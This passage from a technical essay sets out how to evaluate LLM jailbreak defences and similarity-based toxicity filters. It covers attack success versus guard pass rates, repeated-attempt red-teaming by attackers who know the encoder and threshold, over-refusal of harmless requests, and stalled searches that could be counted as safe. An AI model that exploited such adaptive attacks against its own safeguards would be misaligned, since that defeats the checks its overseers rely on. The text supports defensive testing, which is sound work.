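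The guards were generally better calibrated on responses to jailbreaks than on the jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the form of a prompt more than the form of the answer. This is mildly encouraging for filters that check output. However, the guards they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

Cosine similarity isn't a probability, so a similarity filter has no calibration to measure. To estimate the probability that a candidate is toxic from its similarity, the operator would have to measure the share of toxic candidates at each similarity in labelled text, and repeat the measurement after changing the encoder or the examples.

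### Harmless requests and delay

A defence that refuses everything gets a perfect score in a jailbreak test, so the test also needs harmless requests. Wang and colleagues propose judging a defence on security, efficiency and utility together, with these measures:

| Aspect | Measure |
|---|---|
| Security | Attack success rate, and the share of attacks that the guard lets through |
| Efficiency | Average extra delay, and extra memory on the graphics processor |
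| Utility | Share of harmless requests that the guard blocks |

The guard's pass rate and the attack success rate differ because the model can refuse attacks that the guard lets through. If a guard lets through 30 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 20 of those, the pass rate is 30% and the attack success rate is 10%. Comparing the two rates shows how much of the protection comes from the guard. Wang and colleagues measure utility with 805 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval and 1,000 from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark.

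This scheme is a good basis for comparing prompt filters, but it needs changes for a filter inside beam search. The filter can reject a candidate without making the final answer worse, so counting rejections would exaggerate the harm. It can also make the answer worse without causing a refusal, which a count of refusals would miss. The tester should therefore compare answers with and without the filter, preferably by asking people which is more useful without telling them which one was filtered.

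An average delay can also be misleading, because LLMSafeGuard can search endlessly when it finds no acceptable candidate. Suppose a filter adds two seconds to each of 90 requests and never finishes another ten. If the tester leaves those ten out, the average delay is two seconds. If the tester also counts them as safe because they produced no harmful text, the filter seems fast and effective even though it failed to complete one request in ten.

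### Two defences that change places

A defence that stops a larger share of individual attempts may still fail on more requests when each request is attempted many times. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, compared Llama Guard 3 with SAGE, a defence that has the protected model assess a request before answering it. On the model Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and Llama Guard stopped 95.6%. But after 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, SAGE failed on 12 requests and Llama Guard on 10.

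SAGE let through about 20 of the 10,000 attempts, spread over 12 requests. Llama Guard let through about 440, but concentrated on 10 requests. SAGE's large lead in attempts clearly disappears when counting requests, where the difference between 12 and 10 may be due to chance. One likely reason is that SAGE samples its assessment from the model, so the same prompt can get a different decision the next time. A similarity filter is more like Llama Guard in this respect, because it always makes the same decision about the same text.

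The type of attack also affected the results. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, encoding the request weakened SAGE the most, while varying the prompt weakened a defence based on a guard model the most. A test with only one type of attack could therefore favour either defence.

Zhang and colleagues also had the judge grade how useful the harmful answers were. In the experiment where SAGE did worst, an attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests, but only 24 of the 67 answers contained specific information someone could act on. Both figures matter because a vague answer still means the defence failed, but does less harm than a detailed one.

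### A test for a similarity filter

A fair test of a similarity filter should use toxic text from different sources than its demonstration examples. If the examples come from Twitter, the test text could come from news comments and ToxiGen. The tester should also hold out whole types of toxicity, for instance by removing every example about disability and then testing the filter on insults about disability. Splitting one collection at random isn't enough, because both halves would contain the same kinds of insult and often nearly the same sentences.

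The tester should then report how often the filter misses toxic text at different distances from the nearest example. The filter's own similarity score can't serve as the measure of distance, since the filter by definition rejects everything above its threshold and passes everything below it. A second encoder or human ratings would give a more informative result, as in this invented example:

| Similarity to nearest example, by a second encoder | Missed | Texts in test A | Texts in test B |
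|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 2% | 740 | 200 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 15% | 20 | 200 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 60% | 20 | 200 |
| Below 0.3 | 95% | 20 | 200 |
| All texts | | 6% missed | 43% missed |

The filter is the same in both tests. It looks effective in Test A only because most of the texts in that test are close to an example, and a single overall figure would not show this.

Harmless test text needs to be chosen with the same care. The most useful cases are close to the examples in subject or wording: news reports that quote an insult, friendly sentences about groups that hateful posts often attack, restaurant reviews, and refusals that name the harmful act. Ordinary requests about unrelated subjects would produce few false positives and be a poor test of the filter's weaknesses.

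The jailbreak test needs a model that refuses harmful requests. The tester should run it with ordinary sampling, with beam search alone, and with beam search plus the filter. Otherwise, a change caused by beam search could look like an effect of the filter. Two sets of examples are also worth testing, one of toxic comments and one of harmful instructions.

The tester should allow repeated attempts at each request, using different prompts, and report the share of requests on which the filter has failed after one, ten and 100 attempts. Some attempts should come from people who know the encoder and the threshold and are trying to beat this particular filter. In one version of the test, they should also know the examples, which would show how much protection comes from keeping the examples secret.

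The judge should not share an encoder or training data with the filter, and it should read the prompt together with the answer to recognise disguised replies. People should check a random sample of its verdicts, including answers it labelled safe. Without the safe-labelled answers, the tester can correct for false alarms but can't estimate what the judge missed.

The tester should then record each attempt as a harmful answer, a harmless answer, or no answer within a time limit. Reporting timeouts separately prevents a stalled search from counting as a success for the filter. The tester should also report the slowest response times, such as the delay that 5% of requests exceed, because users are more likely to notice those than the average.

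The number of trials limits what even a perfect result can show. If a filter has a true miss rate of *p*, the chance of no misses in 100 independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 3%. A test with 100 trials and no misses is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50 requests, the number Nguyen and colleagues used, the limit is about 6%. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no misses. A hundred variants of one prompt don't count as a hundred independent trials, because the filter may catch or miss them all for the same reason.
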